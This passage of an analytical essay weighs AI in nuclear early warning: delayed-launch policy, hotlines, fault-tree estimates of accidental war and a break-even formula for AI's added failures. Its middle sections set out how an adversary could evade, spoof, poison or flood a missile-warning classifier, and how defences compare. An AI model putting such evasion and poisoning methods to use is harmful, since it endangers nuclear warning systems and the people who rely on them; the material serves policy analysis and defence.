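Another remedy is to remove the deadline. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a policy called "decide under attack", which it credits to Admiral James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. Forces would still carry out the order if the president died or lost contact with them. The delay would give time for data from more sensors to arrive or for warheads to land.

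This would reduce the harm from a bad summary more than any improvement to the summary itself, because officers would have time to find the error. But the proposal creates a new way to fail. For any false warning, the probability of a mistaken launch becomes

probability that the president orders a delayed strike × probability that cancellation fails.

A president may give a delayed order more readily because it seems reversible. If, to use invented figures, the president would order an immediate strike after one false warning in 1,000 but a delayed one after one in 20, the delayed-order policy is safer only if cancellation fails less than one time in 50. Falcone and colleagues reply that after a false warning no warheads would have damaged the communications, so the president would have other ways to cancel. They accept that an adversary could defeat the plan by faking signals across several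 systems and then cutting communications.

A stricter version would forbid any launch until nuclear explosions had occurred. That would remove the need to cancel, but if the president had died, someone else would have to judge whether that condition had been met.

The main objection to waiting is that the United States might lose its silo-based missiles. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of these missiles survived a first strike. Chambers and colleagues accept that a president would face strong pressure to launch early only during a massive attack on nuclear forces. They still oppose giving up prompt launch because they think this possibility makes Russia less confident that a first strike would succeed.

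Both sides prefer forces and communications that can survive an attack, since these make waiting less risky. They disagree about how much deterrence the United States would lose by promising to wait, and neither can measure the loss. Chambers and colleagues themselves consider an attempted disarming strike the least likely of the situations they studied, but also the most serious.

### Asking the other side

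A leader could also phone the country that seems to be attacking. A denial would be weak evidence, because an attacker would probably deny it too. If an innocent government always denied an attack and a guilty one did so 95 per cent of the time, the denial would lower the odds of an attack by only 5 per cent. An explanation that can be checked is stronger evidence. In 1995, if the Russian officers tracking a Norwegian research rocket had known its launch site and planned course, they could have compared them with the radar track.

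The other limit on such channels is time. In Blair's timeline, getting the president and American advisers on one call takes up to five minutes, and a foreign leader would also need a briefing. The channels are therefore more useful before a warning, for announcing launches and exercises. Messmer recommends that all nuclear-armed states hold talks about how they use AI in their military systems. Each government could at least learn from these talks what kinds of mistakes to expect from the others.

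In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel would suit a case like the Chinese ship better than a missile warning. American officials could have asked Beijing about the cargo before anyone tried to board, and an inspection could have tested the answer. But they would first have had to doubt the report, and they discovered the chatbot's part in it only when the operation was about to begin.

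## How an adversary could exploit a known classifier

The false alarms of the Cold War were accidents, but an adversary who knew how a country's warning software scored tracks could try to cause errors on purpose. McDonnell and colleagues count this among the technical risks of using AI in nuclear operations. In published experiments, researchers have quite reliably fooled infrared detectors into missing people on camera, but hiding an ICBM from satellites and radars would be far harder.

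### Who would want to fool a warning system

*Evasion* makes a real attack look harmless to the system. A state planning a first strike would value it most, because the strike might destroy its opponent's missiles and bombers before anyone could order them to launch. A state fighting a conventional war might want it too, since the same American satellites warn of shorter-range missiles. An opponent that discovered the attempt could not easily tell which purpose it served.

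*Spoofing* makes something harmless look like an attack. Few states would gain from convincing a nuclear-armed opponent that it was under attack, because the opponent might retaliate against them. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight might gain, and Hruby and Miller suggest that one might fake signals of an incoming missile attack as a diversion. A more cautious state might cause a series of small false alarms to make crews doubt real ones.

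An adversary could also corrupt the training data, which researchers call *data poisoning*, by altering recordings or their labels so that the model learned to misjudge a certain kind of track. This would suit a patient state with access to a supplier, because any benefit might come years later. Hruby and Miller write that such manipulation is often hard to detect until the model has made a mistake. Missile-warning archives contain few real launches, so a handful of wrong labels would matter more than in a dataset of millions. A state can also influence the archive without breaking into anything, because its own test launches supply many of its opponent's examples.

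Flooding means creating so many harmless tracks that the crew has to rely on the filter. It mainly helps an attacker who already has a way past the filter. The Space Force's 6,500 events a month come to about nine an hour. If an adversary raised that to 900, and the crew needed ten seconds to check each track the filter had labelled doubtful, one hour's tracks would take two and a half hours to check. The crew would have to ignore most of them, so labelling tracks as doubtful would be little safer than hiding them from the crew. But the crew would realize from a hundredfold rise in tracks that something was wrong.

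### The cheapest way across the threshold

Evasion and spoofing of a classifier both work by moving a score across a threshold. For evasion, the adversary looks for the cheapest change *d* to a track *x* that brings the score *s* below the threshold *t*:

minimise cost(*d*) subject to *s*(*x* + *d*) < *t*.

A spoofer solves the same problem with the inequality the other way round.

Suppose a launch scores 0.9, the filter hides tracks that score below 0.1, and each unit of effort lowers the score by 0.2. The effort could be money, lost range or the risk of discovery. Reaching the threshold costs

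(0.9 − 0.1) / 0.2 = 4 units,

so evasion pays only if it is worth more than four units to the adversary. A defender who expects this can change the threshold or the model:

| Defender's change | Units the adversary needs |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Lower the threshold to 0.05 | 4.25 |
| Pick the threshold at random between 0 and 0.2 | 4 for an even chance, 4.5 for near certainty |
| Retrain the model so that a unit lowers the score by only 0.1 | 8 |

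Making the score harder for the adversary to change helps much more than moving the threshold, which achieves little because the adversary can push the score to zero with 4.5 units. A lower threshold also shows the crew more false tracks.

A random threshold does make the adversary less sure of success, which may matter more than the extra effort. Suppose successful evasion is worth ten units, but a first strike that the opponent detects costs the attacker 1,000 units, because the opponent retaliates. After spending 4.5 units on evasion, the attacker comes out ahead only if the probability of success is above

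(1,000 + 4.5) / (1,000 + 10) ≈ 99.5 per cent.

An adversary that had never run the model could hardly be that sure.

### What an adversary could find out

Spies or hackers could steal the model from the armed forces or a contractor. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, notes that military contractors use off-the-shelf hardware and software, which hackers can examine for weaknesses. An adversary with a stolen copy could try out changes in private until one worked.

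An adversary without a copy of the classifier could build a substitute from published research. Bouwmans and colleagues describe many infrared detectors in some detail, including one that divides its training between reducing missed targets and reducing false alarms. Inputs altered to fool one model often fool others trained on similar data, an effect called *transfer*. But the Space Force's filter scores whole tracks, and developers trained it on recordings that an adversary presumably does not have, so a substitute might behave quite differently.

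An adversary could also watch how the other side reacts to test launches. In the example, each clear answer on whether the filter had hidden a track would halve the range in which a fixed threshold could lie, so seven answers would narrow it to less than 0.01. In practice, outsiders don't see the filter's decision, only at most a change in readiness or a public statement about the launch. A government that says nothing may have missed the launch, or may have detected it and chosen not to say so.

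An adversary who tests an early-warning classifier with real launches uses up a missile on each query. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that needed up to 65 per cent fewer queries to the target model than existing approaches. This helps an attacker who can run the model repeatedly, but is of little use against a secret model whose output the attacker never sees.

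### What the experiments measured

Early in the history of deep neural networks, researchers found that small changes to an image could cause large errors. Tamburrini gives examples in which networks mistook school buses for ostriches and renderings of turtles for rifles after changes that a person would hardly have noticed. He argues that nobody can rule out similar errors in nuclear early warning. A human check may help less there, because a track made from a few bright pixels is harder to recognise than a school bus.

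Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, hid people from infrared detectors. In physical trials at more than 25 metres, the attack succeeded over 88 per cent of the time with a detection threshold of 0.5. The researchers had full access to the detector they designed the attack against. For the simulated tests, they used about 120 images of pedestrians that the detector had found with the highest confidence, so the attack had to overcome strong detections.

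Yong and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 could cut the success rate of earlier attacks from over 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. A filter that hid only tracks scoring below 0.1 should be harder still to fool. At a threshold of 0.1, one earlier attack, which searched by trial and error without using the model's internal calculations, was largely ineffective. This suggests that knowledge of the model helps an attacker a lot, though the attacks also differed in other ways.

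The near-infrared study reports consistently high success rates in simulated and physical tests. Its attack could also make the target model give a particular wrong answer, as a spoofer would need to. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial against a missile-tracking radar, or against a radar and an infrared satellite at the same time.

### Why a missile is harder to hide

A person gives off little heat, and the researchers in these experiments had to fool only a camera's software. An ICBM's plume, by contrast, is far brighter than a warning satellite's sensor noise. A missile needs a lot of thrust to reach its target, so an attacker cannot change its brightness or acceleration much without giving up range or payload. A unit of effort might therefore lower the score by far less than the 0.2 in the example. The attacker would also have to deceive the radar.

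A first strike would probably involve many missiles, and hiding most of them would not be enough. If a method hid each missile with a probability of 88 per cent, and the outcomes were independent, it would hide all of ten missiles 28 per cent of the time and all of a hundred about three times in a million. The outcomes might not be independent, though, since a weakness in the classifier that hides one missile may hide every missile of the same type. An adversary with a stolen copy of the model could check in advance whether it does.

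A state able to exploit a known classifier might find it easier to attack something else. NTI (2025) warns that AI and big data enable new attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security. Hruby and Miller describe adversaries who intercept and alter signals to hide a launch, in which case they would not need to disguise the missile.

False data in the network could also create the appearance of an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all early warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the test data of November 1979 for a real attack. He reasons that realistic test data contain everything the sensors would report in an attack, so someone has to check other information to recognise the mistake.

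Lin's argument holds if the AI receives only the false data. Software that also checked with the sensor sites, as the crew did in 1979, could have found the mismatch, and an adversary would have had to corrupt both the data feed and that check.

### What each defence costs

In *adversarial training*, developers add manipulated examples with the correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to resist the manipulation. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) write that methods adapted from visible-light images often give infrared detectors only limited protection and make them less accurate on ordinary images.

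Zhao and colleagues' own method adds physical knowledge to the detector's training. An object's brightness in an infrared image changes with the weather and the time of day, but some kinds of object usually stay brighter than others, and the training favours answers that fit this order. They report gains in both accuracy and resistance to attack on three datasets and six detectors. For one detector on one dataset, resistance improved by an average of 9 per cent over the next-best method. The developers produced these results themselves, using scenes with objects such as cars and people. The approach might suit missile warning, since a rocket plume is reliably hotter than a cloud.

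Another defence is to run several different models and show the crew any track that at least one of them scores above its threshold. Evasion would take 12 units instead of four if an adversary needed a separate change to fool each of three models, but still only four if one change fooled them all. The models therefore need to differ, but the more they differ, the more false tracks the crew has to check. If each model hid 80 per cent of false tracks and the models' mistakes were unrelated, only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, would be scored low by all three and stay hidden.

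People could also review a random sample of the tracks that the filter hides. With illustrative numbers for the Space Force's 6,500 monthly events, the defences compare like this:

| Defence | Cost of evasion | Tracks a month for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| One model that hides 80% of false tracks | 4 units | 1,300 |
| Adversarial training that cuts the share hidden to 70% | 8 units | 1,950 |
| Three unlike models | 4 to 12 units | Up to 3,170 |
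| One model plus a 5% sample of hidden tracks | 4 units, with no guarantee of staying hidden | 1,560 |

The sample adds about nine tracks a day. An adversary cannot avoid it by studying the model, because tracks are chosen at random regardless of their score. If the filter hid all the tracks in a 100-missile attack, the chance that none of them appeared in the sample would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If the crew recognised only half of the launches they were shown, the chance of missing the whole attack would rise to about 8 per cent. Sampling would remain manageable if 900 tracks arrived an hour, since it would add at most 45.

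Checking a sample does much less against a small attack. The sample would miss all of ten missiles 60 per cent of the time, and a single missile 95 per cent of the time. The crew would also have to check the sample while the missiles were still in flight. Tamburrini warns that careful human checks may use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

Another option is software that looks for signs of manipulation. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, existing defences failed against the paper's new attack, but a detector designed specifically for it achieved an F1 score of up to 99 per cent. An adversary who knew about that detector would presumably try to design an attack that evades it.

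Engineers would ideally prove that evasion is impossible below a certain cost. An article on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that good average performance is not enough for NC3 and leaders need guarantees about the worst case. Such proofs are becoming possible for certain classes of AI problem. In the example, a proof might show that no change costing less than four units can hide a launch. But engineers would first have to describe every kind of change an adversary could make, and the proof would not cover any they left out.

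### Forged evidence around a real alarm

Forgers can make a false warning more convincing without tampering with the warning system. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Lin writes that large language models can generate enormous volumes of text and, increasingly, images and video. Using these models takes little expertise, so many more people can now try to mislead a government than could interfere with a satellite.

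*Deepfakes*, which are forged video or voice recordings, could lead an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of a nuclear attack, according to a Foreign Affairs analysis summarised by the Romanian news outlet Digi24. The sensors would have correctly detected a launch, but the forgery would give the leader a reason to fear it.

This could make a large difference. In the example used for combining sensors, one warning raised the odds of an attack to 1 to 100. If a leader has also watched a forged video of enemy forces preparing to strike, and thinks such a video is 50 times more probable before an attack than at other times, the odds become

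(1 / 100) × 50 = 0.5,

which is a probability of 33 per cent. The correct likelihood ratio for a video that anyone could have forged is much closer to 1.

The forger would need good timing or luck for the forgery to coincide with a false warning. If false warnings still came at NORAD's old rate of about two a year, a forgery that people believed for one day would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of coinciding with one, and a campaign that lasted through a month-long crisis would have about a 15 per cent chance. The forger could improve those odds by waiting for an announced missile test, although the announcement would give officials a reason to doubt the forgery.

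Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection software, took part in a NATO experiment on this problem in late 2025. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, experienced military planners received both accurate reports and fabricated material about a fictional region. They repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of one fabricated video, and ordered military action based on it.

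The account comes from a company with an interest in the result. It does not include the number of planners or what a similar group would have done without the video. The planners were also under time pressure and had no real forces at stake. The experiment is weak evidence of how often officers would make this mistake, but it suggests that military experience alone is not much protection.

Forgers have already imitated leaders in real conflicts. Digi24 describes a fake video, released a few weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion, of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. In 2023 another fake showed President Putin announcing a general mobilisation. According to an article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, someone imitated the voice of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to get information from his counterparts. The article also describes AI-generated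 half-truths that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

Governments may use forgeries as well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes an article by Polina Sinovets, who argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in an October 2022 campaign about a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. She thinks the campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO. None of these forgeries is known to have coincided with a false missile warning.

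Officials can guard against forged context by tracing each report to its origin before letting it affect their view of a warning. Tracing takes time, so they would have to do most of it before an alarm. Keeping video and news reports out of any model that scores the sensor data also helps, because a forgery then cannot raise the displayed probability of an attack unnoticed.

### When leaders suspect tampering

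An adversary may do harm without changing any data, if leaders merely suspect that it has. In the earlier two-sensor example, a single sensor detected every attack and gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. Suppose there is also a probability *c* that an adversary controls the sensor's reports and will fake a warning whether or not an attack is under way. The likelihood ratio of a warning becomes

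1 / (0.01(1 − *c*) + *c*).

| Suspected probability of tampering | Likelihood ratio of a warning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 2 |

A suspicion of only 10 per cent therefore removes most of the warning's value. Such doubt would make a mistaken launch less likely, but it could also lead a president to dismiss a real attack.

Suspicion also makes the lack of a warning less reassuring. If the sensor always detected an attack, the lack of a warning would prove that none was under way. If leaders thought there was a 10 per cent chance that an adversary was suppressing the sensor's reports, it would lower the odds of an attack only about tenfold. In a crisis, leaders might therefore raise the readiness of their forces even without a warning, and the other side would see the change.

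A state might treat tampering with its warning system as an act of war. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as Tamburrini recounts, the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on its warning and attack assessment capabilities. This gives an adversary a strong reason not to interfere. But US officials might consider the same response to an ordinary software fault that looked like sabotage, and a third party could try to make its interference look like the work of Russia or China.

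Hruby and Miller write that a machine-learning model's opaque reasoning makes cyberattacks on it harder to detect and repair. An engineer who finds a strange score may not be able to tell whether someone altered the model or it learned a poor rule. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may also give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Officials in the same government could trust the system for years, then abruptly lose that trust in the first serious crisis.

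Hruby and Miller report that automated defences using AI have guarded other computer networks since at least 2005, and they think nuclear networks may need them too, although such defences do not catch every attack. Engineers could also keep a protected copy of the approved model and regularly run the same recordings through it and the model in service. Different scores would show that someone had changed the model after its approval. The comparison would not detect poisoned training data, because both copies would have learned from the same data.

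## Weighing removed false alarms against new failures

The obvious way to compare the false alarms that AI removes with the failures it adds is by how much each changes the yearly probability of a mistaken launch. Researchers have estimated this probability for warning systems without AI. Their estimates are very uncertain, but their models help show which changes would matter.

### Two models of accidental war

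*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because of a false warning. It uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. For a mistaken launch to happen in a calm period, a false alarm has to lead to a threat assessment conference, officers have to raise it to a missile attack conference, and a leader has to decide to launch. During a crisis, a lesser alarm can also start the sequence if staff cannot explain it before the leader's time to decide runs out.

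They treated false alarms as a *Poisson process*, which means that alarms arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate. The yearly rate of mistaken launches is then

*x* = Σ (rate of each kind of alarm × probabilities of all the later steps),

and the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*). The main inputs were these:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences over possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | NORAD's counts for 1977–83 |
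| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | The same counts |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | The Cuban missile crisis and a few lesser alerts |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Average time to explain a lesser alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that a leader launches after the most serious kind of false alarm, in calm | 1 in 3 on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
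| The same, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 1 | No cases |

A computer drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the yearly risk each time:

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or in crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the first interval is 350 times the bottom, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the ranges and trends more weight than any single figure. The historical record narrows the range very little, because the 37 years they counted without a mistaken launch only put the upper bound at 8 per cent a year. They also had to assume that Russia's system works much like the American one and, because NORAD has released no rates since the mid-1980s, that false alarms still occur at the rates of 1977 to 1983.

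The weakest inputs concern human judgement. The one-in-three chance that a leader would launch comes from assuming complete ignorance and then adding one case in which the leader did not launch, so it is not a finding about presidents. If the true chance were one in 100, the estimated risk in calm periods would be about 33 times lower.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the time between an alarm in a crisis and the last moment to retaliate. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning. Under that policy, NORAD's data implied about a 50 per cent chance, during a lengthy crisis, of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. This would be the chance of war only if leaders always launched in response to such an alarm.

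Neither estimate uses evidence of how a leader weighs a particular warning. Both account for an officer like Petrov, who doubted an alarm because it showed so few missiles, only as part of an average.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), which shares two authors with the 2013 paper, presents a broader model with 14 routes to nuclear war and a list of 60 historical incidents. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett declined to calculate a probability because it would take "considerable guesswork". They write that experts disagree too much about how close the past incidents came to war.

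### A few hours of crisis

With the inputs in the table, the two countries would spend an average of about 14 hours a year in crisis, but crises account for roughly half of the mean risk. An hour of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

The difference comes partly from the looser rules for evidence in a crisis and partly from short flight times. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to explain an alarm varies randomly around an average of *y* minutes. If leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that staff still cannot explain the alarm at the deadline is

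e^(−*w*/*y*).

The next table uses the most likely decision times under launch on warning and an average of 3.5 minutes to explain an alarm. The last column shows what would happen if software halved that average.

| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Still unexplained | With explanations twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs at the United States | 20.25 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| ICBMs at Russia | 16 | 1% | 0.01% |
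| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3.25 | 40% | 16% |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | About 0 | 100% | 100% |

Software that helped staff explain alarms sooner could therefore do a lot of good even if it removed no false tracks, but it would not help a country that has no time to decide.

For comparison, the 2013 model also covers two measures that need no new software. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If each secretly lowered the alert level of its forces half the time, the median would fall to about 0.5 per cent. Both measures have drawbacks, since each country would have trouble verifying where the other's submarines were, and a lowered alert is safe only while it stays secret.

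### When AI lowers the risk

The fault tree reduces to a simple rule for judging AI. The yearly risk is the number of false warnings a year times the chance that someone believes one and acts on it. Suppose AI removes a share *r* of the false warnings, multiplies by *m* the chance that each remaining one leads to a launch, and adds new failures worth a fraction *n* of the old risk. Dividing the new risk by the old gives

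(1 − *r*)*m* + *n*,

and AI helps only if this is below 1. If *r* is 0.8 and *m* is 2, the first part comes to 0.4. New failures could then add up to 60 per cent of the old risk before the gain was gone.

| Share of false warnings removed | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 60% | None |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | None | Already worse |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | Already worse | Already worse |

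Each cell shows how much risk new failures could add, as a share of the old risk, before AI stopped helping. All of these values are assumptions. *m* would be above 1 if leaders were more likely to believe warnings because they were rarer, and below 1 if crews used the time saved to check each warning more carefully.

The value of *r* is easy to overstate. The 80 per cent reported for the Space Force's filter is a share of false tracks, and operators dismiss nearly all of those anyway. Suppose, generously, that the filter also removed 80 per cent of the alarms that lead to display conferences, but none of the more serious ones. In the 2013 model, display conferences matter only in crises, which account for about half the risk. About half of those alarms would occur in Russia, where an American filter would have no effect. The total risk would fall by at most about 20 per cent, and probably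 by less, because Russia has less time to decide and so accounts for more than half the risk.

Barrett and colleagues tested what happens when all false alarms become rarer, and the risk fell by less than the number of alarms did. This is because they estimated the chance that officers raise an alarm to the highest level from how many alarms officers had already dismissed. If officers have dismissed all *k* alarms so far, the average estimate is 1 / (*k* + 2). With 74 dismissed alarms the chance is 1 in 76, and with 37 it is 1 in 39, so halving the number of alarms nearly doubles the estimated chance that each one is raised.

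This looks like an *m* of 2, but it reflects the weaker evidence that a shorter record provides, not greater credulity among officers. A filter installed today would not erase the record of alarms that crews have already dismissed, though that record would be a poorer guide if the alarms that still got through were of a different kind.

### Easy alarms and hard ones

The remaining alarms would probably be harder, because a filter removes the easy ones first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning system produces 1,000 easy alarms a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a mistaken launch, and one hard alarm with a one-in-10,000 chance.

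| | Alarms a year | Risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Hard | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1,001 | About 1 in 9,900 |

A filter that removes 80 per cent of the easy alarms leaves 201 alarms and lowers the total risk by 0.8 per cent. Software that caught the hard alarm only one time in ten would lower the risk by about 10 per cent, although the number of alarms would hardly change.

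The break-even formula gives the same answer if *m* is calculated correctly. The average remaining alarm is now 4.9 times as dangerous as before because a larger share of the alarms are hard, although nobody has become more trusting. With *r* at 0.8 and *m* at 4.9, new failures may add only 0.8 per cent of the old risk instead of 60 per cent. Anyone who bases *m* only on how a filter affects people's trust will overestimate the benefit.

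NORAD's records show that the number of alarms can be a poor measure of danger. Display conferences over possible threats rose every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, but there were no threat assessment conferences, which are more serious, from 1981 to 1983. Anyone counting only the display conferences would have concluded that the system was getting much more dangerous. The comparison is complicated by changes NORAD made to its equipment and procedures after the failures of 1979 and 1980.

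*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's paper for the RAND Corporation, describes an alarm that a second type of sensor would not settle. If the United States fired an ICBM with a conventional warhead at a third country on a path that crosses Russia, Russian sensors might establish that there was only one missile, but Russian leaders could still fear that it was meant to disable their electronics with a nuclear explosion high above Russia.

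A similar mistake is possible with averages over time. Suppose AI halves the risk in calm periods but doubles it in crises, when it meets unfamiliar data and leaders are more inclined to believe a warning. If each period accounts for half the old risk, the new total is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25,

an increase of 25 per cent. The system would be safer than its predecessor for more than 99 per cent of the year, so nearly all the experience anyone had with it would be good.

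### How fast each part changes

Even if AI lowers the risk on the day it enters service, the balance can shift as sensors, software and weapons change. To know whether AI removes false alarms faster than it adds failures, one would need to measure several rates. Very little of this is public:

| What changes | Public evidence of its speed |
|---|---|
| Number of false tracks | One monthly count, with no trend |
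| Quality of the filter | One test result, reported as 70 or 80 per cent |
| Software updates | Planned dates for one filter, with no interval between versions |
| Validation | Roughly 65 to 300 real launches a year to test on |

The number of false tracks is probably rising, since newer sensors detect fainter sources. The closest thing to a measured trend is the old count of display conferences, which grew by about 35 per cent a year. If false tracks grew at that pace, a crew with a filter that removed 80 per cent of them would be back to its original workload in about five and a half years. To keep the workload at its initial reduced level, the filter would have to remove 96 per cent by then.

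Filter quality could improve quickly, but nobody has published a second result to compare with the first. In the solicitation for its synthesis engine, DIU asks companies to show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, according to Peck. Those comparisons would help measure improvement if the Pentagon released them.

The filter will need updates when weapons change, as well as when sensors do. Stengel, the Northrop Grumman director, told Defense News that when a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, developers must add it to the filter's training scenarios. He did not say how long that takes. The Space Force planned on nearly three years between choosing the idea and accepting the first version.

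Validation is the only process here whose speed outsiders can estimate, and it is slow. If developers released a new version every year, each would process 65 to 300 real launches before being replaced. A year without a miss would, by itself, leave an upper bound on the miss rate of 1 to 4.5 per cent.

General-purpose AI can spread even faster. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, the Pentagon rolled out GenAi.Mil, a platform for research and document writing, about six months after awarding Google a $200 million AI contract in July 2025. No public source connects the platform to missile warning or establishes that it produced the false report about the Chinese ship. But intelligence reports influence how officials interpret a warning, so this part of *n* could grow without any change to the warning system.

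### Missed attacks and an opponent's doubts

The break-even formula covers mistaken launches but not missed attacks. Missed attacks have one effect on the country that fails to detect them and another on the country considering an attack.

The direct effect of missing more attacks is probably small. If the chance of a nuclear attack is one in 1,000 a year and AI adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance of missing it, the country would miss an additional attack about once in 28,000 years. The attack would have come anyway, but by missing it the country could lose its silo-based missiles, its bombers and perhaps its leaders. Submarines at sea could still retaliate.

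Warning systems do miss launches, at least of shorter-range missiles. A Vietnamese news report, Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống*, describes an interruption in American warnings to Ukraine about Russian ballistic missiles. Secretary of State Marco Rubio attributed it to a "software error". American intelligence also acknowledged that its network had missed some Russian launches. The report does not connect either problem with AI.

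The effect on an opponent could be much larger. A country that believes its rival's filter would hide a first strike has more reason to attempt one. If half of the median risk of 0.9 per cent a year comes from American false warnings, and AI cuts that half by 40 per cent, the risk falls by 0.18 percentage points a year. Counting a mistaken launch and a deliberate attack as equally bad, an equal rise in the opponent's yearly chance of attacking, about one in 560, would cancel that reduction. At the bottom of the model's range, a rise of one in 25,000 would be enough, and nobody can estimate an opponent's intentions that precisely.

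An opponent may also doubt its own warning system or its ability to retaliate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that AI able to find and track other countries' nuclear forces could make those countries doubt that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. They might build more weapons in response. They might also rely more on launching on warning, which would make their false alarms more dangerous no matter how well the American system filtered out its own.

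Barrett imagines how this could go wrong in Russia. A shortage of money has left one northern radar unreliable and the satellite network sparse. The only satellite with a view of the northern United States detects flares near the American missile fields, then stops transmitting because debris has hit it. Russian officers have to decide whether they have seen a launch followed by sabotage, or an oil fire followed by an accident. Better software might recognise the fire, but it could not replace the satellite. A US improvement that made Russia more fearful of a first strike would also make the officers' decision harder.

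A little experimental evidence exists on how foreigners react to nuclear automation, though it concerns automated launch rather than warning. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to respond to imaginary Russian threats during an invasion of Estonia. The public thought an automated threat more likely to end in accidental nuclear use than a threat carried out by people, but the politicians did not. Public support for military spending was also higher after automated threats than after vaguer ones. If leaders worry less about accidents than the public does, announcing that a filter has become safer may do little to reassure them.

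### Optimists, pessimists and the terms they dispute

Schwartz and Horowitz divide earlier writers into two groups. They list Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) and Cox and Williams (2021) among those who think AI could make nuclear rivalries more stable, for example by detecting attacks more accurately and giving leaders more time. They cite Chyba (2020), Johnson (2020) and Futter (2022) for the opposite view, that machines could speed up decisions so much that a conflict escalates before people can step in. The groups overlap somewhat, since Horowitz and colleagues also opposed using machine learning in nuclear operations without human control.

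Optimists mostly argue about *r* and *m*. They expect better detection to remove many false warnings (a high *r*) and leaders with more time to reject more of those that remain (*m* below 1). Stengel responds to worries about *n* by arguing that the filter only assists an operator, who still makes the decision. The evidence for a high *r* is fairly good for false tracks and weak for false warnings. There is no direct evidence for *m* below 1, which depends on crews and planners spending the saved minutes on checking.

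Pessimists mostly argue about *m* and *n*. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) lists false outputs stated with confidence, reasoning that nobody can inspect, exposure to cyberattack and goals that differ from the operators'. It adds that operators may trust AI too much or too little, whether or not it works as intended. Lin thinks some of the risks are inherent in machine learning, in which case more testing would not bring *n* down to zero. Even if he is right, AI could still lower the total risk, as long as *n* is smaller than the gain. Saltini has called on nuclear-armed states to suspend the integration of high-risk AI models into NC3, which would make sense if nobody could show that *n* was small enough.

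People disagree partly because they are considering different systems. A classifier that labels tracks before a separate radar check has a limited *n*. A language model that summarises the evidence for a president could have a much larger *n*, and most of the faults that Saltini and Pan list are typical of such models. Someone could therefore consistently be optimistic about the classifier and pessimistic about the language model's summary.

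Experiments could narrow the dispute over *m*. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as they might be during a real alarm. Such tests would include the crews but probably not the presidents.

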